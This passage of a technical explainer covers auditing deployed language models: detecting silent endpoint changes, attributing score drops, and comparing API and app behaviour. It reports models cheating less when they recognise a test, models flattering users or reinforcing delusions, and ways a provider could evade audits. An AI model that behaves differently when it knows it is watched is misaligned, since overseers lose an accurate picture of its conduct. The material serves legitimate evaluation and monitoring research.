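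The direction of the effect isn't obvious. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar real situations, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured changed the results considerably. A false description moved them in the opposite direction from a true one.

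In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line telling the model that its environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. On a task designed to tempt the model to cheat, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent with the added line, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53 percent. Peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. If the result holds up, a deployer that upgraded from 5.1 to 5.2 would also have changed how the model responds to being tested.

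Test recognition matters for regression tests because they compare versions. If both versions recognise the test equally often and react in the same way, much of the distortion cancels out. But suppose both versions take a forbidden shortcut in 40 percent of real tasks and 10 percent of tasks they recognise as tests. If the old version recognises 20 percent of the test cases and the new one recognises 90 percent, the measured rate falls from 34 to 13 percent, although users would see no improvement. A change in recognition could also hide a real decline by leaving the score unchanged.

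The charity can check for this by grading a random sample of its live replies every week with the same criteria it uses for the test cases. If the live score falls while the test score stays level, either the visitors' questions have changed or the test no longer represents real use. The context records show what visitors asked, which helps the charity tell which has happened.

An outside auditor has no live replies to grade, but can test a model with realistic questions from public conversations. Williams and colleagues repeated their simulation with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The estimated rates of misbehaviour were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when they used OpenAI's recent private data. Simulations with WildChat also correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9 percent of the time, compared with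 50 percent for guessing.

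## Detecting a change from outside with repeated queries

Change detection tests whether a system's replies today could have come from the same distribution as last month's. It needs only the system's inputs and outputs, and unlike a regression test, it doesn't require anyone to decide what counts as a good reply.

The auditor chooses an endpoint, which is one address where one provider serves one named model, and sends it the same short inputs, or probes, at different times. If p₀ and p₁ are the distributions of replies before and after, the test tries to reject the hypothesis that

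p₀(y | x) = p₁(y | x) for every probe x

A reply depends on the context, the weights and the serving stack, so a change to any of them can alter how the system replies to a repeated query. Some queries reveal such a change more clearly than others.

### Comparing two sets of replies

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) uses long replies. Each of its 25 prompts contains 100 characters from a Wikipedia article and an instruction to continue the paragraph. For each prompt, the auditor collects ten continuations of up to 50 tokens from a trusted reference and ten from the endpoint.

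For any two continuations of the same prompt, the software counts the positions at which both have the same token. It then compares the average counts, k̄, in a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD = k̄(old, old) + k̄(new, new) − 2 × k̄(old, new)

Suppose two old continuations match at 12 positions on average, two new ones also match at 12, but an old and a new one match at only 9. The MMD is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. If nothing had changed, all three averages would be about 12 and the MMD would be near zero. Shuffling the old and new continuations together, as Prompt Detective does with embeddings, shows how often chance alone would give an MMD this large.

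With 250 continuations on each side, the test had a median power of 77.4 percent. The changes it was tested on included quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision to save memory, and watermarking, which skews the model's choice of words so that the provider can recognise its text later. The test was much weaker at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. It detected fine-tuning on computer code more than half the time after only 42 training steps, even though the probes were encyclopedia text.

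In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues compared 31 endpoints at nine companies with the Llama weights that Meta had published, for less than $1 per audit. Eleven endpoints had a different output distribution from Meta's weights. The outputs of Perplexity's Llama 3 8B differed from those of Meta's version about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. Only two of the nine companies disclosed optimisations that alter a model's output.

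Nobody outside the provider has reference weights for a closed model such as GPT-6 Sol, so an auditor can only compare the endpoint's current replies with its earlier ones.

Other ways of checking text do worse. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports that classifiers trained to distinguish quantized models from the originals were about 50 percent accurate, the same as guessing. Models asked to identify themselves gave their family and developer but rarely their size or precision, and a system prompt saying "You are LLaMA" often changed the answer. Even with greedy decoding, none of a commercial API's replies to 100 questions exactly matched those the researchers had generated themselves with the same model.

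### One letter and its log probabilities

Some APIs return, with each token, the log probabilities, or logprobs, of the most likely candidates. A logprob is the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a possible next token, so a token with a probability of one half has a logprob of −0.69. A one-token reply can therefore provide between 5 and 20 numbers.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the letter "x", request one token of output and save the logprobs. The numbers fluctuate between identical requests, for the reasons given earlier, so the auditor repeats the request N times in each period and averages the logprob of each candidate token. If āᵢ and b̄ᵢ are the averages for token i before and after, and there are m tokens, the statistic is

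S = (1/m) × Σᵢ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|

If three tokens average −0.4, −1.5 and −3.0 in the first period and −0.5, −1.2 and −3.2 in the second, S is (0.1 + 0.3 + 0.2) / 3 = 0.2. A token missing from a reply's returned list gets the lowest logprob in that list, since its true value can't be higher. Shuffling the replies between the two periods again shows whether chance could explain S.

To compare methods, Chauvin and colleagues built TinyChange, a benchmark that makes 58 altered copies of an open model, some barely different from the original. It fine-tunes the model for between 1 and 512 steps, sets some of its weights to zero (pruning) or adds random noise to them. The team applied it to five models with between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters. They measured accuracy by the AUC, the chance that a method's statistic is larger when it compares the model with an altered copy than when it compares the model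 with itself. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Method | One round of queries | AUC | One round an hour for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | The letter "x", one output token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Benchmark questions | 100 multiple-choice questions on abstract algebra | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 25 Wikipedia prompts, 50 output tokens each | 0.670 | $146 |

The costs are based on GPT-4.1's prices. The margins of error for the first two AUCs overlap, so the clearest advantage of logprob tracking is that it costs less than a thousandth as much. It was also far more sensitive to pruning. It reliably detected the removal of about one weight in a thousand, while the algebra questions required the removal of one in sixteen and Model Equality Testing required the removal of half. All three methods did poorly at detecting LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning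 that changes the model by adding small matrices. One step of LoRA changed a small Qwen model's weights about 1/3,000 as much as one step of ordinary fine-tuning.

The team then sent "x" every hour for more than four months to 189 endpoints run by 10 providers. For each endpoint, the software compared each day's 24 replies with the previous day's. It flagged a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. It found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. People often choose an open model because its weights are public and fixed, but the company serving it can still alter the weights or the software around them.

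None of the 37 changes occurred on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. At the overall rate of 0.86 changes per endpoint per year, about six would be expected there, so luck is an unlikely explanation. The high threshold matters more, because OpenAI could have made many smaller changes without triggering an alarm. An S of 1.0 means that the tokens' probabilities have shifted by a factor of about 2.7 on average, much more than in the smallest changes in TinyChange.

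No provider confirmed any of the suspected changes. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. At least one of the 37 suspected changes was probably trivial, because the text of the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same.

### Inputs with two tied tokens

Most APIs don't return logprobs. Chauvin and colleagues got them from 164 (23 percent) of the 710 endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter. For APIs that don't return them, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) introduces Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT), which needs only the first token of each reply and uses inputs for which the model's top two tokens are tied.

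At low temperature, a tie makes the reply extremely sensitive to small changes. If g is the gap between the two top scores and T the temperature, the first token's probability, ignoring all others, is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−g / T))

When two tokens tie, the gap g is 0 and p is one half at any temperature. Suppose a tiny change to the weights moves the gap to 0.01. At T = 1, p rises from 50 to 50.25 percent, and an auditor would need hundreds of thousands of replies to notice. At T = 0.001, p rises to 99.995 percent, so one of the two tokens almost never appears. If the gap had started at 1, the same shift at T = 0.001 would change nothing, because the top token would be chosen every time both before and after.

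The information each reply gives about the gap is proportional to p(1 − p) / T². With a tie, this equals 1 / (4T²) and grows without limit as T approaches 0, but otherwise p(1 − p) shrinks exponentially and the information approaches 0. The paper proves that the same holds for a whole model and almost any direction of change in its weights.

Coarse number formats round nearby token scores to the same value, creating ties that should almost never happen with exact arithmetic. Small variations between batches then determine which tied token the model outputs. To find inputs that produce these ties, the auditor sends thousands of single-token inputs three times each at temperature 0 and keeps those that produce more than one first token. The auditor then sends each of these inputs 50 more times to set a baseline.

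The theory describes behavior as the temperature approaches 0, but the method uses exactly 0. *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs* reports that many providers' endpoints behave differently at 0 than just above it, for reasons Chauvin can't explain. The evidence that the method works therefore comes more from the experiments than from the proof.

The simplest test compares which tokens appear. If the 50 baseline replies to an input contain both "Hello" and "Hi", and three new ones contain only "Hello", the test reports a change. A model whose tie has broken in favour of "Hello" will always fail this test. But so will an unchanged model whenever its three replies happen to agree:

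2 × (1/2)³ = 1/4

A quarter of the tests on an unchanged endpoint would raise a false alarm. Using five tied inputs and reporting a change if any one of them fails its test would raise a false alarm in 76 percent of rounds (1 − 0.75⁵).

Averaging across the five inputs prevents most false alarms. For each input, the software measures how far the proportions of the new replies are from the baseline, and it then averages the five distances. Against an even baseline, three identical replies are a distance of 0.5 away, and a two-to-one split is only 1/6 away. If all five ties have broken, the average is at least 0.5. With no change, it reaches 0.5 only if the replies agree on all five inputs, which happens once in 1,024 rounds (4⁵). Chauvin and colleagues ran 1,219 rounds, one a day on each of 53 endpoints for 23 days, so they could still expect about one false alarm. For this reason, they counted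 a change only if the average stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least four.

On a larger version of TinyChange with nine models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 with hourly checks that would cost $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. Model Equality Testing, run at temperature 0, reached 0.61 for the same cost and 0.88 for $67 a year. Even after a single step of fine-tuning, B3IT's AUC was 0.87.

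The team found tied inputs on 73 percent of 131 commercial endpoints after trying 1,000 inputs, and on 76 percent after 2,000. The sample favoured cheap models because it excluded endpoints with an average price above $0.50 per million tokens. An earlier search that included some better-known models found dozens of tied inputs for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Anthropic's own API but none for the same model on Amazon's. It also found none for Gemini 3 Flash in 15,000 requests.

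The 53 endpoints came from that earlier search, and eight of them changed during the 23 days. One change matched an entry in Together AI's public changelog. On 29 January 2026, the company had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model with twice as many parameters, so customers who relied on the model's name did not know about the switch unless they read the changelog. Two other changes affected copies of DeepSeek V3 at Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud, around the time Together AI replaced the same model. The other five have no public explanation.

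A broken tie is no longer useful as a probe, so the auditor may need to find new ties after each change. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using the same ordinary prompts for every endpoint. Its Stability Monitor makes 800 short requests per round, converts the replies to embeddings and calculates an energy distance. The energy distance has the same structure as the MMD, but uses distances between replies in place of matching tokens. A betting test then adds up the evidence from round to round.

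The monitor detected changes to the model family, version, inference software and quantization in the first round after each change. It took 18 rounds to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. In December 2025 it also flagged an endpoint run by Parasail, and the company confirmed that it had moved to another hardware provider after a machine failed. Few alarms raised from outside a provider have been confirmed so directly. In November, the monitor had raised an alarm in nearly every round at one endpoint run by DeepInfra. An auditor can hardly identify a single event when an endpoint varies that much.

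### Whether an edited prompt would show up

Both papers on "x" and tied inputs list system prompt edits among the changes they aim to detect, and both cite the Grok incidents of 2025. But TinyChange contains no such edits, because every altered copy in it has different weights and the same context. Leshin and colleagues also include system prompts in their definition of instability, but not in their five validation tests.

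The methods may also detect changes to the system prompt. The model processes the system prompt before the probe, so a new sentence there can shift the logprobs for the first token of the reply, even if the probe is just "x". The shift could still be small. The instruction for Grok to ignore sources critical of Musk and Trump was in the context of every request but mattered only for a few subjects, so it might have moved the logprobs after "x" by much less than 1.0.

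Some changes to the context can't affect the response to such a probe, because the software adds the changed text only when a request calls for it. A bare "x" doesn't bring in Anthropic's system prompt for tool use, so an auditor who sends only that would miss any rewording of the prompt. The charity's search probably wouldn't retrieve leaflet 14 for a single letter either. To check these parts of the context, an auditor has to send probes that bring them in, such as a question about rent.

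The opposite problem, a false alarm, can arise when the provider adds something that changes routinely. If a hidden prompt includes today's date, as GPT-5's did, some ties could break every midnight and set off alarms when only the date has changed.

The choice of endpoints also limits what the field results can show about prompts. For the study of 131 endpoints, Chauvin and colleagues excluded any that reported more than ten input tokens for a one-letter message. A high count is one sign that the provider has added its own text, so the study probably left out some endpoints with long hidden prompts. The study also covered only APIs, whereas the Grok incidents happened in a bot on X, where the public could not set the temperature or output length. Querying xAI's API would not have detected a change to that bot's prompt if the API used a different prompt.

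The most direct test of edited prompts comes from research on relays, companies that resell access to other companies' models. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask a model to pick from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. Each model picks some options more often than others, and those options differ between models. An audit asks five such questions 50 times each and compares the counts with 1,000 stored answers per question from the official API.

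A chi-squared test gives a p-value for each question, and a formula combines the five so that one very low p-value still gives a low result when the other four are high. For instance, one p-value of 0.001 and four of 0.5 combine to 0.005. Across 16 models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the test clearly separated honest service from all 240 possible substitutions. For the four models with calculated costs, an audit cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents.

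Miao and colleagues then kept the model the same and changed its configuration in 26 ways. An alarm in this experiment is a mistake if the goal is to detect swapped models, but a success if the goal is to detect silent changes in context. They ran 100 audits for each combination of model and change, but tested Claude and GPT only on the 13 changes that didn't involve sampling settings.

| Changes to the configuration | Result |
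|---|---|
| Minor: a neutral system prompt, "helpful assistant", a shorter output limit, small changes in sampling | Missed at least 69% of the time on Claude Sonnet 5.5; some often detected on the other three models |
| Moderate: direct answers, lower case, JSON format, an instruction to choose evenly | Missed at most 1% of the time on DeepSeek Flash; results varied widely on Claude and GLM-5.3 |
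| Large: a persona, a long neutral context, a preference for the first, middle or last option, near-greedy decoding | Always detected on GPT-6 Sol; usually on the others, but some missed in all 100 audits on Claude and on DeepSeek Flash |

For Claude, every change in the last row was new text in the context, and the audit missed some of them every time. The labels describe the edits, and an edit that looks large may not affect which colour a model picks. An audit can therefore easily detect a prompt edit on one model and miss it on another, and an auditor can't assume that a method that detects one step of fine-tuning will also detect a new paragraph of instructions.

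These questions require neither logprobs nor a temperature setting, so a journalist auditing a consumer app could type them into the chatbot. Each question would need a new conversation with memory turned off, and running 250 conversations by hand is tedious.

### Testing a setting without a reference

Reference measurements also go out of date. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (Zhang, Zhang and Liu, 2026) compared one model's accuracy at high and low reasoning effort on four dates, using the same kind of problem each time. The gap ranged from 0.07 to 0.26. An auditor with only the figure from the first date might have accused an honest relay of reducing the effort.

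The SWAP method compares a service with itself. The auditor sends the same puzzle twice in random order, once at the effort level the customer pays for and once at a lower level. If the relay secretly treats both requests alike, either answer is equally likely to be better. The paid request would then win seven times in a row with probability (1/2)⁷, or about 0.8 percent. A betting test like those used for regression testing adds up the wins and certifies the relay once the evidence is strong enough.

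SWAP could certify 20 of 27 models when they were served honestly, with as few as 14 requests. On a relay that the team controlled, it wrongly certified 3.7 percent of downgraded services. In the field, six of seven commercial relays failed certification on at least one model. An honest relay can fail, because the test assumes that the relay cheats and may not gather enough evidence to reject that assumption. A relay that delivers high effort when the customer paid for maximum can still pass if the auditor compares it with low effort, because the paid request will still tend to win.

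The comparison can reveal that a service ignores a setting, but it doesn't detect changes that affect both requests equally. If a provider edited the system prompt for everyone, SWAP would probably give the same result as before.

### Hiding a change and blocking the test

A provider that wants to deceive auditors can look for their probes. Cai and colleagues describe a provider that recognises known test questions, answers them with the genuine model and sends other queries to a cheaper one. A prompt of "x" sent every hour and a burst of thousands of single-token messages are both easy to recognise. Chauvin and colleagues argue that treating probes differently could create inconsistencies elsewhere and would damage the provider's reputation more than an undisclosed update. Their argument is plausible for a large company but less so for an anonymous relay.

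Disguising the probes helps keep a provider from recognising them. Logprob tracking works with almost any prompt, and its AUC varied by only about one point between prompts of 1.5 and 33 tokens, so an auditor can use ordinary questions for slightly more money. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, designed their test to avoid recognisable patterns, but the auditor has to run an authentic copy of the model, so the test can't be used on closed models.

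Mixing is harder to counter. If a provider randomly sends a share π of requests to a substitute, the difference between the two distributions shrinks to π times its full size. The MMD is a squared distance, so it shrinks to π² times its full size, or one twenty-fifth when π is 20 percent. When Cai and colleagues mixed 20 percent of replies from a quantized Llama model with 80 percent from the original, Model Equality Testing detected the mixture about 5 percent of the time, no more often than it raises false alarms. B3IT has the same weakness. If a tie has broken on only a fifth of requests, the replies split 60–40 instead of 50–50, and 15 replies are too few to detect the difference.

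Partial changes also happen by accident. Chauvin and colleagues cite infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that degraded up to 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 and went undetected for weeks. With enough requests, an auditor can estimate the share of traffic affected. In simulations with the colour and number questions, when half the traffic was affected, 250 requests were enough to estimate that share to within about six percentage points. This assumes that the relay treats the audit like any other traffic.

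A provider could also train the substitute model to pass the test. *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free" (2026)* describes fine-tuning a weak model to imitate a stronger one's fingerprint, which undermines Model Equality Testing and other tests. A pass is therefore always weaker evidence than a failure. *Real Money, Fake Models (2026)* applied Model Equality Testing to unofficial resellers and found that one reseller's GPT-5 differed from OpenAI's. It also warns that a pass doesn't certify faithful service, because the test covers only the sampled replies.

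Most silent changes probably involve no deception, and the obstacles to detecting those are more mundane. On 24 September 2025, between 16:00 and 17:00 UTC, OpenAI began to require at least 16 output tokens from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API. The hourly monitoring recorded the change because its one-token requests started to fail. The new minimum would raise the yearly cost of an hourly "x" query from 14 cents to about $1.70, which is a nuisance but would not make monitoring impractical.

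Withholding logprobs makes it harder to detect changes from outside. Providers of closed models have a reason to withhold them, since researchers have used logprobs to work out parts of a model's internal structure. Several major companies removed or restricted related features after that work appeared. Chauvin suggests providers should at least return logprobs for open-weight models and for models behind the frontier, where theft isn't a concern.

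B3IT depends on the first token the model produces, which an auditor can't see if the model reasons before answering and the API hides the reasoning. This happened on two Amazon endpoints. Where the API allows it, an auditor can switch reasoning off, but the test then covers a mode that customers may not use.

Several of these obstacles apply to recent Claude models. Anthropic's API returned no logprobs when Cai and colleagues surveyed providers in March 2025, so logprob tracking is impossible if that policy still holds. Customers have also been unable to set the temperature since Claude Opus 4.7, so auditors cannot use the low temperature that makes B3IT so sensitive. They can still compare ordinary sampled replies, as Model Equality Testing and the questions about colours and numbers do, but on Claude Sonnet 5.5 those questions did not reveal most of the minor changes.

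## Working out which layer changed

Suppose the charity's nightly test score falls from 84 to 70 percent in the first week of December. The charity has to find which layer caused the drop before it can repair anything. This task is known as attribution.

When test scores drop, the team starts with the easiest checks. It grades some saved replies again to make sure the grader hasn't changed, then compares the manifests and the model names in the provider's responses from before and after the drop. Suppose both differ. A colleague added "Ask for any missing details before you answer" to the system prompt on Tuesday morning, and the provider pointed the model's alias at a newer snapshot that afternoon. Both changes came between the same two tests, so their dates don't show which one caused the drop. Picking the more suspicious-looking change can lead to the wrong answer, as it did in an analysis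 of Claude Code's logs in early 2026.

### Four combinations of context and model

If the old snapshot is still available, the charity can run its test cases on every combination of old and new context with old and new model. The results might look like this, with invented scores:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Old context | 84% | 82% |
| New context | 83% | 70% |

Let sᵢⱼ be the pass rate with context i and model j, where 0 means old and 1 means new. The drop then splits into a context effect C, a model effect M and an interaction I:

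C = s₁₀ − s₀₀ = 83 − 84 = −1

M = s₀₁ − s₀₀ = 82 − 84 = −2

I = s₁₁ − s₁₀ − s₀₁ + s₀₀ = 70 − 83 − 82 + 84 = −11

Together they make up the full 14-point drop. The interaction is the part of the drop that appears only when both changes are present. Here, the old model asked one question and then answered, while the new model takes the added line literally and keeps asking for details. A colleague who tested the edit on the old model would have seen almost no harm, and so would a provider that tested the new model with the old prompt.

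The prompt edit accounts for 1 point of the drop if it comes before the model update and 12 points if it comes after, so its share has no single value. This matters little for the repair, because restoring either the old prompt or the old model recovers nearly all of the loss.

An interaction is harder to measure than a simple difference because it combines four noisy scores. At the error rates used earlier for regression tests, detecting this one takes about 410 runs per combination, and detecting a 3-point interaction takes about 5,600. As with other comparisons, the charity should alternate the versions within the same hour.

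Each additional changed component doubles the number of combinations, so eight components give 256. A quicker method is to restore half of the changed components, test, and continue with whichever half contains the fault. This finds one bad component among eight in three rounds, but it can fail if the fault depends on two components that end up in different halves.

### Missing combinations

Once the provider withdraws the old snapshot, nobody can run the new prompt on the old model. The charity still has its saved score of 84, and on the new model it can measure 82 with the old prompt and 70 with the new one. The edit therefore lowers the score by 12 points on the new model, but the charity can't tell whether it was always harmful (C = −12, I = 0) or became harmful only with the new model (C = −1, I = −11). The model effect is also less certain than before, because the 84 was measured on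 another day and perhaps on a different serving stack.

Researchers run into the same problem. In *Challenges of Auditing*, Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026) put 50 patients' questions to GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 in April, both through the API and in ChatGPT. When they added ChatGPT's new health mode to the comparison in August, GPT-5.4 was no longer available in ChatGPT, so they could test the mode only with GPT-5.3.

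If the provider rewrites the hidden context it adds on the day it releases new weights, the "new model" column contains both changes, and M measures their combined effect. That may be enough for the charity, which can't edit either, but not for someone who wants to know whether a company retrained its model or only gave it new instructions.

An outside auditor of a chat app sees even less. The auditor has the old context with the old model and the new context with the new model, so the only equation is

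C + M + I = −14

Every split that adds up to −14 fits the evidence equally well. Published prompts can help narrow the possibilities. While Anthropic's API offers both Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, an auditor could run each model with both published prompts to test whether Claude's bullet points come from the wording of Fable 5.1's prompt or from its weights. The test would lack the app's tools and memory, so the result might not hold in the app.

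### Replaying a recorded context

The charity replays a request by sending the recorded context again and comparing the new reply with the old one. If the record is complete, any systematic difference must come from the weights, the serving stack or the provider's additions. Because single replies vary by chance, the charity replays a few hundred records and grades each old reply alongside the new one. It can also swap one component before sending, such as by replacing the current leaflet 14 with the October edition, to see how that component affects the reply.

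Replay goes wrong when tools return new results. Pu and colleagues found that, with web search on, repeated runs of the same question on GPT-5.4 shared only 17 to 18 percent of the pages they cited (shared pages divided by all distinct pages in the two replies). A replay with live search therefore changes the model's input along with whatever else has changed. Playing back the saved results avoids this until the model asks for something new. If the new model sends the calculator a different income, the record has no result for it, and the rest of the conversation can't follow the recorded one.

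Memory can make another user's complaint hard to reproduce. According to *Remembered as Brief* (2026), stored preferences can make models leave out information that a decision depends on. For Gemini, a long memory without any such preference raised the share of answers with missing information from 16 to 40 percent, and a preference buried in that memory raised it to 63 percent. An auditor who replayed the user's question from a fresh account would be testing the model under the conditions that produced the 16 percent rate.

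A lawsuit that Pu and colleagues cite alleges that ChatGPT tailored its health advice to a man's religious identity and failed to recommend immediate care for a pulmonary embolism. Testing that claim requires a record of what ChatGPT had stored in memory about the man that day. For *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (2025), researchers asked ordinary users to enter set questions in their own ChatGPT accounts and upload the memories it had stored about them. Users could withhold those memories for privacy reasons, which limits what researchers can later reconstruct.

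Companies also release changes gradually or run experiments that give different users different versions. If the provider assigns versions by account, sending more queries from one account won't reveal the other versions. An auditor needs 29 accounts for a 95 percent chance of including at least one from an experiment that covers a tenth of users (1 − 0.9²⁹). In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) compared three accounts per provider and found no statistically significant differences. Three accounts have only a 27 percent chance of including one from an experiment that covers a tenth of users, so the check could easily miss it.

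### Three bugs with unchanged prompts and model names

Context records alone are not enough to work out which layer changed. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three infrastructure faults that made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025. All three were in the serving stack, so a deployer could have logged every byte it sent and found nothing wrong.

The first bug began on 5 August. Anthropic was preparing servers for a context window of a million tokens, and its routing software sent some ordinary Claude Sonnet 4 requests to them by mistake. At first this affected 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August a routine load-balancing change sent many more short requests to those servers, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted. About 30 percent of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. Routing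 was "sticky", meaning follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users had a long run of bad replies while others noticed nothing.

On 25 August, Anthropic misconfigured its TPU servers, which use Google's AI chips. A speed optimisation occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely. English replies could contain Thai or Chinese characters, and code could contain obvious syntax errors. The problem affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

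The remaining fault came from an attempt to fix an older one. The model calculated probabilities in a 16-bit format, but the compiler, which translates code for the chips, converted some steps to 32 bits. Different steps could then identify different tokens as the most likely, and the most likely token was sometimes dropped altogether. Anthropic had added a workaround in December 2024. In late August it rewrote the code and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a fault in "approximate top-k", a fast method of finding the most probable tokens. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, this method returned completely wrong results. Anthropic confirmed the fault on Haiku 3.5 and suspected it on Opus 3. It couldn't reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as well.

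Replay would have been unreliable for this last fault because the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. The outcome depended on unrelated operations and even on whether engineers had turned on their debugging tools.

A regression test would also have had trouble detecting the early misrouting. If the charity had used Sonnet 4 and every misrouted request had failed its test, a pass rate of 80 percent would have dropped by only 0.64 points. Detecting a drop that small takes about 62,000 runs before the change and as many after. In the worst hour the drop would have been 12.8 points, which 180 runs could detect, but only if the charity had run them during that hour.

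Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety tests and released changes to small groups first, but these checks also missed the faults. Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a wrong token in the middle of a task might not change the final score. Each fault also produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, and the complaints looked like random variation. When complaints spiked on 29 August, Anthropic didn't immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change.

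Privacy rules slowed the search further. Anthropic limits when its engineers can read users' conversations, particularly those that users haven't submitted as feedback, so the engineers couldn't freely examine the failures they needed to reproduce. The restriction protects users, but the charity's separate store for visitors' messages would cause a similar delay.

Anthropic corrected the routing, reversed the other changes and switched to an exact method for finding the top tokens. It added a check for unexpected characters to its release process and developed tests that better distinguish working from broken versions of its software. It also promised to run quality tests continuously on its live systems and build tools for investigating user feedback without weakening privacy.

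A deployer's records would still have helped, because an unchanged manifest would have ruled out the deployer's own edits. A deployer could also have sent the same recorded contexts to Claude on another company's cloud. The token corruption and the compiler fault didn't affect Amazon's or Google's platforms, so a difference in results between platforms would have suggested a problem with Anthropic's servers. But identifying the misrouting required a log of which server had answered each request, which only Anthropic could keep.

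### The tested product and the used product

An auditor may also find a fault in a product that the public doesn't use. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (November 2026) reported on a test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 14 percent of the answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated, as were a third of Claude's. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit said it got comparable results on the web interface.

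Meta raised a similar objection in 2024. When Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reported that testers had rated about half of five models' election answers inaccurate, Meta called the results meaningless because the testers had used APIs. The objection is reasonable, but companies can use it to excuse any bad result unless someone checks the app. The nonprofit did check the app, which weakens Anthropic's explanation, though a small check would weaken it less. With 50 questions on each interface and an error rate of one in three, the margin of error on the difference would be about 18 percentage points.

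In a much larger comparison, Wang and colleagues sent questions from nine benchmarks to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, submitting each question to the API and the app within seconds of each other. API scores averaged 3.4 points higher. On a test of whether a model sides with whoever is telling the story, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 72.6 percent through the API and 44.2 percent in the app.

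They then tried to make the API behave like the app. When they added system prompts that had circulated online, the API's answers varied from run to run about as much as the app's, but the average absolute gap in accuracy only fell from 6.5 to 6.4 points. Changing the sampling settings made no significant difference, and changing the reasoning effort made a significant difference in one of eight tests. The circulated prompts may have been incomplete or out of date, so the experiment doesn't rule out the app's actual system prompts as a cause of the gap. The team also couldn't confirm that the app and the API used the same weights.

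The gap between API and app doesn't always run in the same direction. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, held 56 conversations of 20 turns each with GPT-4o and GPT-5, in which a simulated user expressed conspiratorial or delusional ideas. They used API endpoints that OpenAI provides for evaluating the app's models. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as flattery and reinforcing delusions, through the API as in the app. GPT-5 behaved somewhat worse in the app. When they tested one API endpoint again two months later, its behaviour had reversed, so someone comparing an API in March with an app in May could mistake an update for a difference between API and app.

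The April results from Pu and colleagues form a real two-by-two comparison, with the app and the API in place of old and new context. The table shows how often replies invited the user to continue, either by asking for details or by offering to produce more.

| | GPT-5.3 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| API | 70.7% | 98.7% |
| ChatGPT | 98.0% | 67.3% |

Using the app raised the rate by 27 points on GPT-5.3 and lowered it by 31 on GPT-5.4. The average effect across both models is close to zero, but the interaction between app and model is about −59 points, so an auditor can't use the gap measured on one model to correct API results for the next. The GPT-5.4 runs also used extended reasoning and web search, so weights were not the only difference between the two sets of runs. The medical content of the replies was steadier, with conditions, tests and treatments overlapping almost as much between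 app and API as between repeated runs on either one.

A change can also affect only the app. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) scored how far models endorsed a pseudo-scientific claim. In November 2025, Grok 4.1 Fast scored 74.8 through the API and 71.7 on the web. In a later round, the API score was still about 75, but the web average was 5.5, with many scores of zero. Anyone who monitored only the API would have missed one of the largest changes in the study. The cause could have been a new system prompt or different weights on the website, but the scores don't show which.

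The table below lists what an investigator might find after an alarm. The last column gives another explanation to rule out before blaming the likely cause.

| Evidence | Likely cause | Also possible |
|---|---|---|
| Saved replies now get lower marks | The grader changed | The system changed too |
| The manifest changed, and restoring the old context restores the score | The deployer's edit | An interaction with a new model |
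| The manifest is the same, the reported model name changed, and the old snapshot still scores well | New weights | New provider instructions released with them |
| Restoring either the old context or the old model recovers most of the loss | An interaction between the two | Chance, if there were few runs |
| The score recovers with saved tool results but not with live ones | A change in a tool, the index or the web | Ordinary variation in search results |
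| Identical requests now have a higher input-token count | New text from the provider | A new way of counting tokens |
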